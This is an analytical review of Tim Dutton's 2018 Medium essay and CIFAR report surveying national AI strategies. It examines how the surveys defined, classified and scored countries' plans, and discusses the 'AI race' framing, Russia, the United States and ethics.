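# Tim Dutton's surveys of national AI strategies

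## Tim Dutton and his 2018 essay on national AI strategies

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for supporting the development and use of artificial intelligence and handling its effects on matters such as jobs, privacy and public services. Canada, Japan, Singapore, China and the United Arab Emirates all issued one in 2017, and Tim Dutton, an AI policy researcher based in Canada, counted 18 by November 2018. Dutton wrote two early surveys of the field. The first, *An Overview of National AI Strategies* (2018), was an essay on the blogging platform Medium that he kept adding to over the summer. In December, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) published his more systematic report, *Building an AI World* (2018). In it he defined a strategy as a coordinated set of government policies with the clear aim of maximising AI's benefits and minimising its costs. The essay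 has no definition, and its contents are more mixed as a result.

### Canada's plan and the first strategies

Governments had technical and commercial reasons to act when they did. In *Global AI race*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2018) cite five years of progress with deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples through many layers of simple connected units, and the business interest that followed. South Korea acted in large part because of a single event, the March 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Two days after the match, the government announced ₩1 trillion for AI research over five years.

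Researchers at Canadian universities had helped to create deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. They were in demand abroad, and the Canadian government worried about losing them. In its 2017 budget, it argued that "activity needs to remain in Canada" if the country was to benefit. It proposed C$125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, to keep and attract leading academics and to train more graduate students. The money was to be administered by CIFAR, an institute that already ran a research programme called Learning in Machines & Brains. Its members included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning.

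CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the institute's web page on the plan as it stood in September 2018, lists four goals:

- to increase the number of outstanding AI researchers and skilled graduates in Canada
- to establish linked centres of scientific excellence in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto
- to develop "thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI
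- to support a national research community

Three institutes, Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto, carry out much of this. They nominate researchers for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which include money for graduate students. According to the Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a news release from the day the Vector Institute launched, the government also hoped to attract companies looking to invest in AI. A separate programme, AI & Society, pays for working groups on policy questions, and another runs summer and winter schools and an annual meeting of the chairs.

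Dutton described the plan as lasting five years. The budget's passage on AI gives the sum but no time frame, but CIFAR listed the results it expected "over the next five years". The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a later official summary, dates the first phase to 2017–2022.

He also called Canada the first country to release a national AI strategy, and Japan the second. Both plans date from March 2017, and the order depends on what counts as a national strategy. Bareis and Katzenbach date government strategy papers from 2016, when the Obama administration published three reports on AI in its last months. South Korea's ₩1 trillion in funding came before those reports. The CIFAR report opens with the narrower, safer claim that Canada's was the first *fully funded* strategy of its kind.

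### Dutton and Politics + AI

The essay appeared in Politics + AI, a Medium publication. In a note at the end, Dutton described himself as its founder and editor-in-chief and wrote that he also did contract work for governments and companies that wanted to learn about the political risks and opportunities of AI. He did not mention a university or institute in the note.

Within six months he was writing for CIFAR, which ran one of the strategies he was describing. Brent Barron, his co-author on the report, had a closer connection to that strategy. In its staff biography *Brent Barron*, CIFAR credits him with a key role in designing the 2017 plan, which it calls the world's first national AI strategy. There is no sign that Dutton's connection to CIFAR led him to flatter Canada, since he presented the Canadian plan as narrow in both surveys, but it is still relevant to the question of which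 country came first. The known record of his career ends with the CIFAR report of 6 December 2018, and no later publication has been found that can be securely attributed to him.

### How he built the essay

Dutton opened by saying that a race for global leadership in AI had begun. He then named the governments that had released strategies and wrote that no two were alike, because each focused on different aspects of policy. He listed seven aspects: research, the supply of AI specialists, education and skills for everyone else, the adoption of AI by companies and public bodies, ethics and inclusion, regulation and technical standards, and data and digital infrastructure.

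After that come the entries, in alphabetical order, mostly one to three paragraphs each. A typical entry has the date of the strategy, the body that wrote it, its main aims, a few flagship programmes and a sum of money where there was one. Many also cover what the government had done since. The seven themes play no further part. Dutton did not use them as headings within the entries, and he did not mark which strategies touched on which theme, so a reader who wanted to know how many governments had plans for, say, open data had to go through the whole text and count. (For the CIFAR report he turned a similar list, of eight policy areas, into an actual sorting scheme.)

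Dutton promised to update the essay continuously and asked readers to leave a comment if he had missed a country or got something wrong. He also planned a longer article on each country. He did not explain how he had found the strategies.

The first version of the essay, dated 28 June 2018, had 15 entries. On 13 July Dutton added eight: Italy, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand, the Nordic-Baltic region, Sweden, Taiwan and Tunisia. He added Malaysia, Poland and Russia on 25 July, bringing the total to 26. In that period he also revised the entry on Germany twice and those on the United Kingdom and the United States once each.

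Much of this growth came from adding older documents that the first version had missed. The original introduction, which survives in an undated Lifeboat Foundation repost titled *An Overview of National AI Strategies*, names 12 governments or regional bodies with strategies. The introduction from a month later names 17. At least four of the five additions predate the essay. Taiwan's premier had announced its plan in January 2018, an Italian task force had published its white paper in March, and the Swedish government and the Nordic-Baltic ministers had issued their documents in May. Dutton was bound to miss some strategies because he worked alone and depended on readers for corrections, but the update history at least makes these gaps visible.

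### The entries on Canada and China

The Canadian entry has two paragraphs. One gives the strategy's funding, duration, four goals and three institutes. In the other, Dutton called it "primarily a research and talent strategy", without the investments in strategic sectors, data and privacy measures or skills programmes he had found elsewhere. He added that the Canadian government did have such policies, but kept them outside the strategy.

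In the same budget as the C$125 million, the government proposed up to C$950 million over five years for "superclusters", business-led groupings of companies and research institutions in industries such as advanced manufacturing and digital technology. The government noted that a larger supply of AI talent would help firms that wanted to bid for an AI supercluster. None of this is in Dutton's entry, and his own rule excluded it. He recorded the content of the strategy, which may be a small part of what a government is doing about AI.

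Canada has since added some of what its strategy had left out. The second phase, dated 2021–2031, added commercialisation and technical standards to research and talent. It received C$443.8 million from the 2021 budget and a further C$174 million in 2024. CIFAR kept the talent and research work, with C$208 million over ten years. In June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a renewed national strategy called AI for All, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The chairs programme remains part of the strategy. CIFAR said in its *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) that over 140 chairs had been appointed so far, and it welcomed a plan to expand the group to nearly 200.

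Dutton considered China's Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, published in July 2017, the most comprehensive of the strategies. It covers research, industry, talent, education, standards and regulation, ethical norms and security. He summarized the plan in three steps: by 2020, China's AI industry was to match its competitors; by 2025, the country was to lead the world in some fields of AI; and by 2030, it was to be the primary centre of AI innovation, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion renminbi and related industries worth 10 trillion. He also noted that China intended to recruit the world's best researchers and take a leading role in the global governance of AI.

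The entry then describes a follow-up plan through 2020 with four tasks: developing intelligent products such as vehicles and service robots, developing the sensors and chips they need, encouraging intelligent manufacturing, and improving conditions for the industry through training resources, testing and cybersecurity. It ends with a US$2.1 billion technology park in Beijing.

The Canadian and Chinese figures measure different things. Canada's C$125 million is public spending, while the 1 trillion renminbi is the size the Chinese government hoped an industry would reach. Dutton gave no figure for total state spending on the Chinese plan, and in the CIFAR report he classed it among the plans that had no funding when first announced.

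The entry lists security among the plan's subjects, but it also leaves out that the Chinese leadership openly wanted AI partly as a tool for governing its own population. Bareis and Katzenbach quote the plan's promise that AI will raise the level of "social governance" and play an irreplaceable role in "effectively maintaining social stability". They describe a double approach in which the Communist Party lets markets develop the technology but keeps control of its direction. Other omissions matter less, such as the follow-up plan's target precision of 0.005 degrees for the stabilisers of consumer drones, a detail that a short survey does not need.

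### What the list mixed together

The 26 entries range from plans that governments had adopted and funded to advice they had received and statements saying only that they would like a strategy. The table gives ten examples and the status of each in the summer of 2018, as the entries describe it.

| Entry | What it describes | Named in the introduction as a released strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| France | A presidential plan with €1.5 billion by the end of the five-year term | Yes |
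| Sweden | A guiding document without specific policy announcements | Yes |
| Finland | Two interim reports by a steering group, with the final report due in April 2019 | Yes |
| Italy | A white paper on AI in public administration, with no certainty that the new government would fund it | Yes |
| Mexico | A white paper commissioned by the British Embassy, its future unclear after an election | Yes |
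| Nordic-Baltic region | A joint declaration by ministers | Yes |
| Australia | AU$29.9 million over four years in the federal budget | No |
| Kenya | An 11-person task force on blockchain, AI and other new technologies | No |
| Malaysia | A framework announced by a prime minister who had since left office | No |
| Poland | A first roundtable on a future strategy | No |

Dutton was open about most of this. He wrote that the status of the Mexican paper was unclear and that Australia did not yet have a strategy, and the introduction to the July version said that the essay also covered countries with only an intention to develop a strategy or some related policies. The weak point is the list of 17 at the top, where Mexico's unfunded white paper and the Nordic-Baltic declaration count the same as France's €1.5 billion strategy. Dutton seems to have listed a country if it had a document about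 AI strategy. If funding had been the test, Australia would have been included and Italy left out. A few months later, using a written definition, Dutton counted Australia among the funded strategies and moved the European Union, one of the 17, to those still in development.

Readers also can't rank the entries by spending, because Dutton left sums in national currencies and in whatever form each government announced them. Singapore's S$150 million and South Korea's ₩2.2 trillion cover five years, while Taiwan's NT$10 billion is an annual budget. The Danish money pays for a digital strategy that also covers big data and the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to the internet), and the £300 million in the British entry is private investment. The essay has no common score, and Dutton's description of the Chinese plan as the "most comprehensive" is his impression as a reader rather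 than the result of a count.

### Circulation

Other sites soon picked up the essay. The Lifeboat Foundation's repost has the introduction with 12 names, so whoever posted it probably copied the text within about a month of publication. The repost includes a comment, not found in Dutton's text, that the "horse race" between countries should bring AI to an IQ of 100 by 2029. The Living Library, a website that collects work on innovation in governance, printed the later introduction under Dutton's name.

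On 28 August 2018 Maarten Botterman, a consultant, sent the essay's full text to an Internet Governance Forum mailing list on AI, the Internet of Things and big data. The United Nations convenes the forum to discuss internet policy. Botterman recommended the essay in one line as an overview of AI policies around the world. His email shows that the essay reached internet policy specialists within two months of publication, but does not show how many people read it. The list's archive still has the text as it stood that day, including all 26 entries, the update history and the captions, but not the pictures or links.

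## How the CIFAR report defined, sorted and scored strategies

Unlike the essay, the CIFAR report has a written definition, a fixed set of headings and a score. Dutton was the lead author, with contributions from Brent Barron and Gaga Boskovic. The data run to November 2018.

### The definition and its exclusions

The report defined a national AI strategy as a coordinated set of policies to maximise AI's benefits and minimise its costs, and Dutton called "coordinated" the key word. He did not count the United States because its federal government, though it was funding AI research and removing regulatory barriers, had no overall strategy to guide policymakers.

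He also left out countries whose broader strategy on innovation or government reform included AI without focusing on it. His examples were the Czech Republic's RIS3 strategy and Brazil's E-Digital strategy. He did not count single initiatives that were not part of any strategy, such as Nigeria's announcement of a national agency for robotics and AI research.

The resulting list had 18 strategies, up from 17 in the July version of the essay. The report added Australia and Germany, and it dropped the Nordic-Baltic ministers' declaration without explanation.

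Dutton included strategies that met only part of the definition. The one-page profile of South Korea's plan in the report's appendix has entries under research, talent and industry but none under ethics, skills or inclusion. The plan's stated goal is to make the country a major player by 2022 and catch up with the United States and China. Little in the profile seems likely to minimise the costs of AI. Dutton also used the word "policies" loosely, since some of the 18 documents were recommendations from outside task forces that no government had promised to carry out.

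### Funded strategies, guiding documents and the rest

Dutton sorted governments into four groups. The first has nine members, whose strategies came with specific policies and funding when first announced. *L’ère de l’IA* (Dutton, Barron and Boskovic, 2018), the French version of the report, gives the dates and sums.

| Government | Date | Money announced |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | March 2017 | C$125 million |
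| Singapore | May 2017 | S$150 million over five years |
| Denmark | January 2018 | DKK 75 million in 2018, then DKK 125 million a year until 2025 |
| Taiwan | January 2018 | NT$36 billion over four years |
| France | March 2018 | €1.5 billion over five years |
| European Union | April 2018 | A rise in annual AI investment to €1.5 billion by the end of 2020 |
| United Kingdom | April 2018 | £950 million from government, universities and industry |
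| Australia | May 2018 | A$29.9 million |
| South Korea | May 2018 | ₩2.2 trillion |

Unlike the essay, the report also gives these sums in US dollars. They range from US$21.6 million for Australia to US$1.95 billion for South Korea. They are still not fully comparable, because the British figure includes money from industry and the European one is annual investment rather than a plan's total cost.

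The second group consists of nine guiding documents, which set objectives for later policy but had no funding when first announced. They came from China, Finland, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. By November 2018, five of these governments had started to carry them out, Italy had done so in part, and Germany, India and Mexico had not begun.

A government could have both kinds of document. In the United Kingdom, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jerome Pesenti, a former IBM vice president, reviewed the AI industry at the government's request and published their report in October 2017. The government included many of their 18 recommendations in its funded strategy six months later. Dutton listed the United Kingdom only once, as a country with a funded strategy.

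The third group consists of twelve governments still developing a strategy. Germany and the European Union are also among the 18, because each had published one document and promised a fuller plan by the end of the year. The other ten were Austria, Estonia, Israel, Kenya, Malaysia, Malta, New Zealand, Poland, Sri Lanka and Tunisia. They were at very different stages. Israel had just announced five committees to prepare a strategy, while Malta had a task force whose tasks included creating a citizenship test for robots.

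Only the United States and Russia are in the fourth group, countries with AI policies but no coordinated strategy. Dutton noted that observers widely saw both as key actors in the "global AI race" and that both funded substantial AI research through their armed forces. The report did not score either country's AI policies.

The report distinguishes funded strategies from guiding documents by when the government announced the money. China is in the unfunded group because it announced the US$2 billion technology park in Beijing after publishing its plan, even though the park is worth more than 20 times Canada's strategy. This rule favours governments that announce their funding and plans together over those that publish their aims first and fund them in stages.

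### The eight policy areas

Dutton sorted the contents of each strategy under eight headings:

- **Scientific research:** new centres or programmes for basic and applied AI research, or more public money for existing research.
- **AI talent development:** money to attract, keep and train AI specialists, including research chairs, fellowships and master's and PhD programmes.
- **Skills and the future of work:** help for students and the wider workforce, such as digital skills, lifelong learning and education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.
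- **Industrialization of AI technologies:** programmes to get companies to adopt AI, including investment in strategic sectors, funding for start-ups and smaller firms, and support for regional clusters.
- **Ethical AI standards:** councils or committees to write standards or regulations for ethical AI, and funding for research on AI systems whose workings people can inspect and understand.
- **Data and digital infrastructure:** open datasets and platforms, test environments and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.
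- **AI in the government:** pilot programmes that use AI to improve public administration and services.
- **Inclusion and social well-being:** measures to make the growth from AI benefit everyone and to bring people of diverse backgrounds into the AI community.

The report's categories rework the seven aspects in the essay. Dutton split AI adoption into industry and government, separated inclusion from ethics, and dropped the heading for standards and regulations, most of which he moved under ethics.

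The scheme has no heading for security or defence, so Dutton and colleagues put that material under other headings. Their profiles list South Korea's large defence projects under industrial policy. They list the Chinese plan's aim of maintaining social stability under inclusion, next to better health care, education and pensions. That is a generous reading, given what the Chinese leadership meant by stability, and it means that a strategy can get credit for inclusion for a policy of political control.

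### The emphasis score and the heat map

Dutton then scored each strategy on each policy area, judging how much funding and attention the area received. He called this a measure of emphasis. He displayed the scores as a heat map, a table with strategies down the side, policy areas across the top and the darkest shading for the greatest emphasis. To treat the strategies alike, he looked only at what each contained when first announced.

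The score compares policy areas within one strategy. If country A spends $12 million of its $20 million AI budget on helping companies adopt the technology, that is 60 per cent, so its cell for industrialization is dark. If country B spends $200 million of its $2 billion budget on the same thing, that is only 10 per cent, so its cell is pale, although B is spending almost 17 times as much as A. This could easily happen, since real budgets differ by a factor of 90. Dutton warned that a light green cell might stand for more investment than a dark green one in another country. Readers can compare cells along a row of the map, but its layout makes it tempting to compare them down a column too.

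A bigger problem is that Dutton did not publish a scoring rule. He did not give weights for funding and attention, explain how he measured attention, or say whether a second person checked the scores. Readers cannot tell how he scored an area with a long chapter but little funding, or one with a short paragraph but a lot of funding. The nine guiding documents had no funding to assess, so their scores must rest on attention alone. The shading for France and China therefore measures somewhat different things, even leaving aside the size of the budgets.

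Johnny Kung, lead author of CIFAR's second edition (2020), replaced the measure with a scale of how specific each strategy's policies were. He contrasted this scale with trying to give each policy area "a unique ranking", which suggests that Dutton had ranked the eight areas of each strategy in 2018.

### Results

Industrialization was the top priority in 8 of the 18 strategies and research in 7. The text does not name the other three, but Italy and the United Arab Emirates are likely candidates, since their plans were mainly about using AI in government. Research was among the top three priorities in 16 strategies and industrialization in 13. Inclusion was the lowest priority overall and the future of work the second lowest.

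Dutton presented industrialization as the most highly prioritized area, with research "a very close second". Industrialization came first in one more strategy than research did, but research leads by a wider margin when top-three places are counted. Without a scoring rule, a difference of one strategy is too small to show much about which ranked higher. It is safer to conclude that governments put both well ahead of social policy, since one or the other came first in 15 of the 18 strategies.

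Five strategies touched on all eight policy areas and seven on four or fewer. Readers can roughly check these counts against the profiles in the French version. China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union have entries under all eight headings, matching the report's count. Australia, Canada, Italy, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have four or fewer. The seventh could be Sweden, which has no profile, or Singapore, which has five entries but probably should have four.

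Singapore's entry on the future of work says that public and private universities should not teach AI only to science and engineering students. The same sentence appears in the Mexican profile, and it fits Mexico's white paper better than a Singaporean research programme. Japan's entries on ethics and government describe a trans-disciplinary AI centre and a national competence centre, both of which Dutton had listed in the essay as recommendations to the Italian government. These look like copying mistakes. They may not have affected the heat map, but readers can't check this without the working behind it.

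Dutton's main finding was that nearly all the strategies were unique, with only Australia and Singapore sharing similar areas of focus and investment. In the conclusion he went a little further and wrote that no two had the same set of priorities. If he did rank the areas, this is less surprising than it sounds. Eight areas can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and a strategy that covers only four of them still has 1,680 possible rankings. Eighteen governments could agree on most of AI policy and still produce 18 different lists. The finding is a good reason not to treat the strategies as copies of one another, but it doesn't show how much they differed.

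### Three types of funded strategy

Dutton grouped the nine funded strategies by their areas of emphasis, which gave him three types.

Canada and South Korea had *research and talent* strategies. Canada's plan centred on its institutes and research chairs. South Korea planned five new research centres and six graduate programmes to train 5,000 specialists. It was also funding industrial projects, including AI chips, but Dutton judged these were not the top priority.

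Australia, Denmark, Singapore and Taiwan had *industrialization* strategies. They also paid for research and training, but their main aim was to get companies to use AI, either by building a cluster of AI firms or by strengthening existing businesses. Taiwan's government, for example, planned an international innovation centre for 100 AI start-ups.

The European Union, France and the United Kingdom had *comprehensive* strategies, with money for nearly all eight areas. The British plan included private investment, new money for research, fellowships named after Alan Turing, and funding for science and technology education. It also included a centre for data ethics, spending on digital infrastructure and a council to advise the government. France's strategy counted as comprehensive although its profile has no entry on the future of work. Dutton expected Germany to join this group once it released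 its funded strategy.

Dutton counted the guiding documents as a fourth type, although the first three types are defined by what a strategy contains and this one by its lack of funding. As a result, China's plan, which covers all eight areas, is in the same category as Italy's white paper on public administration. He described the guiding documents as more comprehensive and more varied than the funded strategies as a group, and sensibly attributed this to their purpose, which was to advise policymakers on what to do in future. They could also include aims without having to fund programmes to meet them.

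### The refusal to rank countries

Dutton wanted to give policymakers, businesses and civil society groups an overview of what governments were focusing on. He wrote in both the summary and the introduction that he was not trying to compare or evaluate the strategies, and he thought it was too early to identify best practices.

The report gives no overall score and identifies no best strategy. CIFAR was running one of the 18 strategies, Canada's, so a ranking from the institute would have been difficult to trust, especially if its weights were unpublished. Canada's profile has entries in only four of the eight areas.

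Dutton still had to compare the strategies to sort them into types, and he described the aims of the British strategy as "far more comprehensive" than those of the two narrower types. He avoided judging which strategy was better or would work, and he did not try to find out whether governments had spent the money they announced.

### Australia in and out of the list

Dutton's classifications depended heavily on how he defined a strategy. In July, for example, he wrote that Australia had no strategy yet, but by November he counted it among the countries with funded strategies because he had reclassified the same A$29.9 million budget item.

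Dutton gave the strategy's title as the Australian Technology and Science Growth Plan, which was mostly about other things. The Department of Industry, Innovation and Science's *Portfolio Budget Statements 2018-19* (2018) puts the government's investment in research, science and technology at about A$2.4 billion over 12 years, including A$1.9 billion for research facilities, A$260 million for satellite positioning and A$26 million for a space agency. AI has one short paragraph, about a measure to support business by building up the country's AI capability. The AI money is a little over 1 per cent of the A$2.4 billion, and Computerworld's *Budget 2018* (2018), a news report, also describes it as part of the broader plan.

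Dutton's rule excludes broad innovation strategies that include AI without focusing on it. It is difficult to see why the rule excluded Brazil and the Czech Republic but not Australia.

The AI measure could arguably be counted on its own. Dutton accepted budget announcements as one form a strategy could take, and this one combined a technology roadmap, a standards framework, a national ethics framework, research projects, PhD scholarships and school programmes. According to Information Age's *Budget 2018* (2018), its funding went to the industry department (A$26 million), the national science agency CSIRO (A$2.3 million) and the education department (A$1.5 million). But the roadmap was supposed to identify opportunities and guide later investment, which suggests the government was still working out its strategy.

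Australia's type is also debatable. Dutton put it under industrialization, which fits the measure's stated purpose of supporting business. But much of the money went to research projects and doctoral scholarships, which fall under the report's own headings for research and talent. Without a scoring rule, another reader could reasonably have grouped Australia with Canada.

In the second edition, Kung listed Australia as having a strategy in development. By then CSIRO and the industry department had produced the ethics framework and the roadmap, and the federal government was working on a full strategy. Kung counted only 12 of the original 18 as published national strategies. By his criteria, Australia, Denmark, the European Union, Finland, Germany and Italy did not have one in 2018, although four of the six had since published a new strategy.

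The Australian Government published its own AI plan, *Australia's AI Action Plan*, in 2021. In it, the industry minister, Christian Porter, put direct federal investment in AI since 2018 at almost half a billion dollars. The 2018 measure would be about 6 per cent of that. The government's *National AI Plan* (2025) now covers the whole economy, with separate arrangements for defence, intelligence and law enforcement.

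The choice also affects the results for 2018. Dutton described private-sector use of AI as the key focus of the Australian strategy, so it was presumably one of the eight with industrialization at the top. Without it, industrialization and research tie at seven each. Denmark's wider digital strategy was also a doubtful case, and Dutton gave it the same key focus. With both countries removed, research leads seven to six.

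## Dutton's views on competition, ethics and gaps in government plans

Dutton's two surveys mostly describe other people's intentions, such as President Macron's ambition to make France a global leader in AI. Dutton gave few opinions of his own, and he kept them short. In the CIFAR report, he called governments' attention to AI "not misplaced" and cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add US$13 trillion to economic activity by 2030. He gave no matching estimate of the costs, although his definition of a strategy covers both benefits and costs.

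### The race for leadership

Dutton himself claimed at the start of the essay that the race for leadership in AI had "officially begun". The word "officially" suggests that he thought governments had entered the race by publishing strategies. The only evidence he gave was that 17 strategies had appeared in fifteen months, but governments might also publish plans at the same time because a technology has just become useful or because they are copying each other.

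Many governments did talk as if they were competing. Finland wanted to be among the world's top countries at applying AI, and Denmark wanted to lead the digital revolution. Bareis and Katzenbach noticed the same ambitions across the strategies and complained of "grandiose ambitions and rather vague specifications". Dutton simply adopted this language, which they thought shapes later policy and the way people understand the technology.

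His entries also describe plenty of cooperation, which makes "race" a poor summary of them. The German government proposed joint research with France, Indian planners hoped to spread their AI applications to the rest of the developing world, and the British Embassy commissioned Mexico's white paper. Italy's plans for its public administration had little to do with competing with other countries.

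Dutton was more careful by December. In the CIFAR report he put the word "race" in quotation marks to mark it as other people's term. He himself observed that governments had never before released national plans for the same technology almost simultaneously, which is much closer to what his evidence showed.

### Putin's remark and Russia's budget

Dutton objected that observers often cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world" as evidence of an AI arms race, and left out the context. The opening of *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, is an example. Putin made the remark on 1 September 2017, in answer to a question about AI, while speaking to students in Yaroslavl at a national "open lesson". He also said that a monopoly would be undesirable and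 that Russia, if it became a leader, would share its know-how with the entire world. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reports that he compared this to the way Russia shares its nuclear technology.

Meyer used the context to correct reports that Putin had said Russia would use AI to take over the world. Dutton instead set aside whether Russia would really share anything and focused on the words "if we become leaders", which he thought confirmed that Russia was far from leading. The phrase is weak evidence for that, since the president of a country in close second place could have said the same. Putin's opening remarks that day are better evidence. In the Kremlin's transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he twice told the students that other countries had more advanced technology, though he was speaking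 of technology in general.

Dutton's other evidence was a spending figure from *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (Bendett, 2018). Samuel Bendett, a Russia specialist at the American Foreign Policy Council, put Russia's annual domestic investment in AI at "probably around" 700 million rubles, or $12.5 million. He called this paltry next to the billions that American and Chinese companies were spending. Dutton quoted the figure but left out the next sentence, in which Bendett wrote that private investment was expected to reach 28 billion rubles ($500 million) by 2020, 40 times as much. The omission makes Russia look more hopeless than Bendett did, but it doesn't overturn Dutton's conclusion, since Bendett thought the larger sum would still be a fraction of the global total. Bendett also made a possible exception for electronic warfare, where he expected the Russian military's fastest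 breakthroughs.

It is also unclear how much military research the 700 million rubles includes. The substantial military funding that Dutton mentioned in the CIFAR report is hard to reconcile with a national total of $12.5 million, unless much of it falls outside that total. A small budget is also weak evidence against an arms race, because a country that is losing an arms race is still taking part in it.

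Dutton was right about Russia's position, and eight years later it has not improved. The economist Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, describes GigaChat and other Russian AI as niche products for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. He blames the war in Ukraine, sanctions and the emigration of specialists, and more fundamentally the lack of secure property rights and independent courts. If he is right, a larger AI budget in 2018 would not have helped much.

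### The United States without a strategy

Dutton wrote that "unlike other countries" the United States had no coordinated national strategy to increase investment in AI or respond to its effects on society. Several other countries in the essay had no strategy either, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the United States was the most important of them and had come close to having one.

Dutton considered the Obama administration's three reports the foundation of a strategy. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* made recommendations on regulation, public research, automation, fairness and security. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* covered publicly funded research, and *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* covered the effects of automation and possible policy responses.

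Dutton described the Trump White House's approach as markedly different and oriented to the free market. Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, used similar words himself. He praised "our free market approach to scientific discovery" in a quotation that appears in Parker (2019), in *Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of White House slides. At a summit with industry in May 2018, Kratsios announced four goals:

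- to maintain American leadership in AI
- to support the American worker
- to promote public research and development
- to remove barriers to innovation

These left out part of the administration's policy. A federal summary of the administration's AI priorities, published by the standards agency NIST, also includes strategic military advantage, the use of AI in government services and leadership of international negotiations on AI.

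Dutton found it unclear how much the US government was spending on AI. The Obama administration reported spending $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015, and the Trump White House announced that spending on "AI and related technologies" had since grown by more than 40 per cent. Dutton could not tell where the growth had come from but suggested the military as a likely source. He cited an estimate by the analytics firm Govini that the Pentagon spent about $7.4 billion on AI and supporting fields in 2017, up from $5.6 billion in 2012.

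Dutton's guess may be correct, but these figures are not enough to confirm it. Govini's Pentagon figure is almost seven times the 2015 total for the whole government, so the two must measure different things. Govini's includes big data and cloud computing. The two also cover different years, and neither includes classified research.

Some people in industry shared Dutton's view that something was missing. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, attended the May summit and called for a national AI strategy that would prioritise research funding and access to government data, according to the South China Morning Post's *White House assures Google, Facebook AI won’t get heavy hand*. The administration did have some coordination through the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Kratsios had announced at the summit and whose members were the government's most senior research officials.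 The committee held its second meeting on 30 November 2018, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). Dutton mentioned the committee in the essay but not in the CIFAR report, which was published six days after that meeting. A research committee would not have met his definition of a strategy.

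The race became official American policy on 23 July 2025, when the second Trump administration released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes the goal as "global dominance", a stronger term than the leadership Dutton wrote about. The plan contains over 90 federal policy actions, but former US diplomat Max Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, still complained of the lack of a single federal roadmap. He pointed out that five federal agencies had launched overlapping pilot projects on trustworthy AI in the 2025 fiscal year.

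### Ethics, inclusion and the risks of advanced AI

Dutton treated ethics and inclusion as areas of policy alongside others such as research and data. He didn't argue that they should come first, and when he reported that inclusion ranked last in the strategies, he didn't criticise governments for it. The gaps he pointed out were mostly in funding, coordination or follow-through. In the French entry, for example, he noted that the mathematician Cédric Villani's report had recommended concentrating on health care, transport, the environment and defence, but Macron had talked only about the first two.

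He did single out two governments. He called India's approach unique because it aimed at social inclusion as well as economic growth. NITI Aayog, the government think tank that wrote the strategy, chose health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport as the sectors where AI would do the most social good. It also recommended an ethics council at each new research centre and guidelines on privacy and security for each sector. "Unique" is an exaggeration, since Dutton's own entry on Denmark mentions wealth "for all Danish people" and Tunisia's planners wanted equitable development. India's strategy does seem to have given inclusion more weight than theirs, though it was only a set of recommendations.

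In the British entry, Dutton described the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a key programme because the government wanted to lead the global governance of AI ethics. A House of Lords committee had also recommended that the United Kingdom host a summit in 2019 to agree international norms. According to Dutton, China also wanted to lead the world in ethical norms. He did not comment on two governments with very different political systems competing for the same role.

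Neither survey has a category for the risks of advanced AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems or one developer gaining overwhelming power. The essay mentions the safety of AI systems only in passing, in the entries on the European Union's planned ethics guidelines and on Sweden. The nearest heading in the CIFAR report is ethical standards.

Others had already raised these worries. Meyer had linked Putin's comment on monopoly to the fear, shared by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, that a superintelligent AI might develop so fast that competitors could not catch up. Hogarth's essay *AI Nationalism*, published in the same month as Dutton's, treated progress in machine learning as a possible source of instability between states. In Dutton's defence, he was sorting what governments had written, and they may have written very little on the subject, but he could have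 recorded that with a column of empty cells.

### Objections to the race and to national strategies

In *Why working together is the only way to reap the benefits*, an October 2018 column written with Joshua Entsminger, Esposito and Tse (2018) questioned whether AI strategies should be national at all. They accepted that the country that won the AI race would probably capture most of the technology's value. But data flows follow borders only incidentally, and algorithms trained on data from one country may pick up that country's biases. If governments treat chips as proprietary technology, innovation may slow everywhere. National programmes also compete for the same small pool of specialists.

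Dutton's entries support the point about specialists, since Canada, China, France, Germany and Taiwan planned to attract talent from abroad. The rest of the argument is mainly against isolation. A government can fund research institutes and still share data, and several governments in the essay planned something similar. Esposito and Tse also listed the United States and New Zealand among countries with national strategies, although Dutton had found that neither had one.

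In a 2023 paper for the think tank Chatham House, Arthur Holland Michel objected to the language of an AI race, though he considered it governments' sovereign right to pursue AI. He allowed that "race" might be an acceptable turn of phrase in a strategy, but he expected trouble once governments had to put ethical safeguards into practice. If an advantage seems urgent enough, a state may skip the safeguards, or come to value ethics only as a way to get ahead. The British and Chinese ambitions to lead on ethics show how easily the second could happen, though they do not prove that either government is insincere.

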